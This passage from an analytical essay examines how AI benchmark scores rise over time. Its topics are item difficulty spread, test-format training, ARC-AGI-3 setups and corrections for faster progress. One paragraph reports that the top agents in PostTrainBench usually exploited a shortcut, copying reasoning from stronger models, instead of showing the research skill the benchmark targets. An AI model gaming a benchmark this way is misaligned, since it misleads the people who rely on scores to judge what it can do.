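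Selecting against models can also make the remaining items blunter, which flattens the curve. HellaSwag's builders generated wrong answers that weak models mistook for correct ones. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) measured the noise in a 410-million-parameter model's results on individual items and found about three times as much on HellaSwag as on MMLU, after adjusting for difficulty. This is probably because the right answer and the best wrong answer have similar probabilities, so small random differences in training can change which one the model picks. In the example with a spread of 0.8, the item width would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.75 to cancel the narrowing from discarding the easier half of the items.

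A filtered benchmark can be steeper and still last longer. In the example, a model at the midpoint of the original set has to gain 1.15 capability units to score 90% on that set, but 1.47 units to score 90% on the questions it failed. If models gain 0.55 units a year, filtering delays a 90% score by about seven months.

### Precision at one level or coverage of many

Some builders may also want a narrow range of difficulty because it makes a benchmark better at separating models of similar capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, by Håvard Tveit Ihle and Mathias Bynke, compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument that is accurate only within a certain range. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of the same difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level but gives little information about models far above or below it. Using questions of more varied difficulty covers a wider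 range of models but leaves fewer questions near any one level.

The size of this trade-off follows from a simple relation:

error in capability = error in score / steepness of the curve at that point

Suppose each benchmark has 1,000 items with an item width of 0.4, and the only error comes from randomness between attempts. At the midpoint, the standard error in capability is 0.016 units if all items are equally hard and 0.023 if their difficulties have a spread of 0.8. The benchmark with equally hard items is therefore better for comparing models near its midpoint.

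For a model 1.5 units above the midpoint, the broad benchmark becomes the more precise of the two, still measuring capability to within about 0.045 units. On the narrow one, the model would get all 1,000 items right about nine times out of ten, so the score would only show that the model is well above the midpoint. At 0.55 units a year, the best models cover those 1.5 units in less than three years.

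Benchmark builders therefore have a reason to make a steep benchmark if they want to rank today's best models, and a shallow one if they want to follow progress for years. Ihle also created WeirdML, whose curve is more than twice as wide as ARC-AGI's. WeirdML can separate models over a much longer stretch of progress but, if scores on the two benchmarks are equally noisy, it is less sensitive to small differences between models near its midpoint.

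*The Benchmark Ceiling* makes a similar point with a mathematical model. In it, an item is most useful when its difficulty matches the capability of the best AI models, and becomes less useful as they move past it. Builders then have to replace easy items with harder ones, which become increasingly expensive to write under the model's assumptions. Replacing items tends to keep their difficulties close together. This could be one reason Lewis found steeper average slopes among benchmarks released from 2024 onwards, although the fitting method could also have produced that difference.

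### Training for the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score by preparing models for its format or subject, without using any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested how much this matters, using 56 base models (models not yet adapted for chat or instructions) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

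They then trained every model on the same extra material and retested the models. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. Giving the extra training only to older models recreated a gap of similar size. The newer models' advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from earlier practice on this kind of task.

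Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation. Newer models scored 11 to 12 points higher than older ones on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag when the questions were in the lettered format that MMLU uses, but no higher when the same questions were in the cloze format. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions removed that gap too.

Scores could therefore rise on MMLU and stay flat on ARC Challenge over the same period, at equal compute, just because developers had started to train for one answer format. The 19-point gain on GSM8K is almost a quarter of the 80 points between 10% and 90%. If developers adopt such training while a benchmark's scores are rising, the scores rise faster.

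Targeted training can have the opposite effect on the curve of scores against training compute, replacing a long flat stretch and a late rise with a more gradual climb. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much compute the older models needed before their MMLU scores rose above chance. After practice on 64,000 examples, this fell from about 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a factor of 23. A straight line in the logarithm of compute also fitted the scores much better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95.

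Evidence from more recent benchmarks is weaker. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks released since 2024 on which at least one major AI company had reported a score with those on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, with an average p-value of 0.22. But the comparison included only 9 reported and 10 unreported benchmarks, and one published score is a crude sign that developers trained for a benchmark, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

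A constant advantage of 0.12 units would bring the midpoint forward without changing the width. The curve becomes narrower only if the advantage grows as scores rise. If it grew from zero to 0.12 on a benchmark with a width of 1.10, general capability would have to rise by only 0.98 units, so the benchmark would look 11% narrower.

Ho and colleagues classify ARC-AGI as a reported benchmark and WeirdML as an unreported one, so targeted training might explain part of the difference in their widths. To explain all of it, models' advantage on ARC-AGI would have to grow by about 34 ECI points as their scores rose, while the average gap of 0.12 units is only about 3 points.

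Some benchmarks have shortcuts that developers or AI agents can exploit. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent gets ten hours and one processor to improve small language models. According to shash42, the two best agents usually trained the small models on reasoning written by stronger models. Scores could rise quickly once agents learn which stronger model to copy, even if the agents get no better at the research skills the benchmark seems to test.

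Leaked questions can also change the curve's shape. If every model has memorised the same 10% of the questions, those questions raise the minimum score, and the spread in difficulty among the rest stays the same. If questions leak while scores are climbing, the score jumps. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that easy questions leak more often because they circulate more widely, but does not measure this. If that is right, leaks would make easy questions easier relative to hard ones, widening the spread and flattening the curve.

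### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

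In the standard setup, the model can carry forward notes that it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the highest in the standard setup, but it scored 98.4% at medium effort in the adapted one. Many of the failures in the standard setup therefore seem to come from losing earlier reasoning rather than from an inability to solve the games.

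In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026). Two months of model development had added about 8 points in the standard setup, while changing the setup had added 37 points for GPT-6 Astra.

If the log-odds of the score had risen steadily between March, when the score was 1%, and November, when it was 70.3%, going from 10% to 90% would take a little over six months. That is faster than any of the benchmarks in the earlier comparison over time, although the standard curve is still incomplete. A curve from the March scores to the adapted 100% would look faster still, but part of its rise might come from the new setup.

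The choice of games may also have contributed to ARC-AGI-3's fast rise. ARC Prize calibrated the games' difficulty by testing people, and humans can solve every game. This kind of selection removes the hardest games, and the scores under 1% show that almost none were easy for models. The games could therefore be fairly similar in difficulty. However, difficulty for humans doesn't reliably predict difficulty for AI, and the fast rise alone cannot show how much the games vary.

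Systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-2 didn't improve faster than general models. The winning score in ARC Prize's competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take about 15 months, compared with 12 months for the best general models. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. However, the winning systems can run offline and probably used much less computing power than frontier models.

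### When general progress speeds up

Faster AI progress reduces a benchmark's width in years but doesn't change its width on the capability index. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of the best models over time, using the data to determine where the lines met. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. Scores on a benchmark with a width of 1.10 units would take 3.1 years to rise from low to high at the earlier pace and 1.6 years at the later one.

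The evidence for a sudden change is suggestive at best. The pace rose by a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold for an acceleration. When they tested the method on artificial data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons also seem to have grown faster from 2024, but many of the same models contribute to both trends, so the two are not fully independent.

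If the two rates are right, we can correct for them by adding up the capability gained during a benchmark's climb:

capability gained = 0.352 × years before April 2024 + 0.689 × years after

Dividing the result by a common pace, such as 0.55 units a year, gives the time the climb would have taken at that pace. For example, a benchmark with a width of 1.10 units that reached 10% in April 2023 would gain 0.352 units in the first year and the rest over the next 1.1 years. At the common pace, this 2.1-year climb would take 2.0 years.

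WeirdML's estimated climb is 3.3 times as long as ARC-AGI's in months, and the uneven pace of progress explains only a small part of that gap. The formula gives a gain of 1.87 capability units while WeirdML's predicted score rose from 18% to 80%, and 0.98 units while ARC-AGI's rose from 14% to 91%. Scaling both to the range from 10% to 90% gives widths of about 2.8 and 1.0 units, a ratio of 2.7, which is close to the ratio on the index.

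The correction depends on the scale used to measure capability. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* warns that apparent speed-ups in benchmark scores have no clear meaning unless the scores have natural units. Stretching the upper part of the capability scale would make recent progress look faster and make recent benchmarks appear to cover a wider range of capability. Two benchmarks that rose during the same period can be compared in years without correction, as long as models improved equally fast in both domains.

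This last condition often fails. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and reasoning training seems to have helped with competition mathematics more than with many other tasks. On the OTIS Mock AIME, the score rose from 9% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73% for o1, while estimated capability rose from 1.97 to 2.28. Those figures imply a width of only 0.41 units. From o1 to GPT-5, the score rose to 91% and estimated capability to 2.65, which implies a width of 1.23 units.

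A single logistic curve should give the same width in both cases. Part of the threefold difference could come from a few very hard problems that slowed the final gains in score. But the same pattern would appear if the first reasoning models brought a gain specific to mathematics, and correcting for the pace of general progress would not remove that effect.

In a domain where reasoning training helped less, the correction would overestimate a benchmark's width. Suppose that general capability rises by 0.689 units a year while models' skill with images still rises by only 0.352. Scores on an image benchmark with a true width of 1.10 units would take 3.1 years to rise from low to high, and the correction would give the benchmark a width of 2.15 units.

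Measuring progress with a separate index for each domain could reduce this error. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a general index of 155 that performs on mathematics benchmarks like a model with an index of 160. If such a 5-point lead had developed during the AIME's 22-point climb, models would have gained 27 points in mathematics. However, each domain index contains few benchmarks. Epoch AI also scales each one to the same level as the general index, and this scaling could hide a lasting difference in pace between domains.
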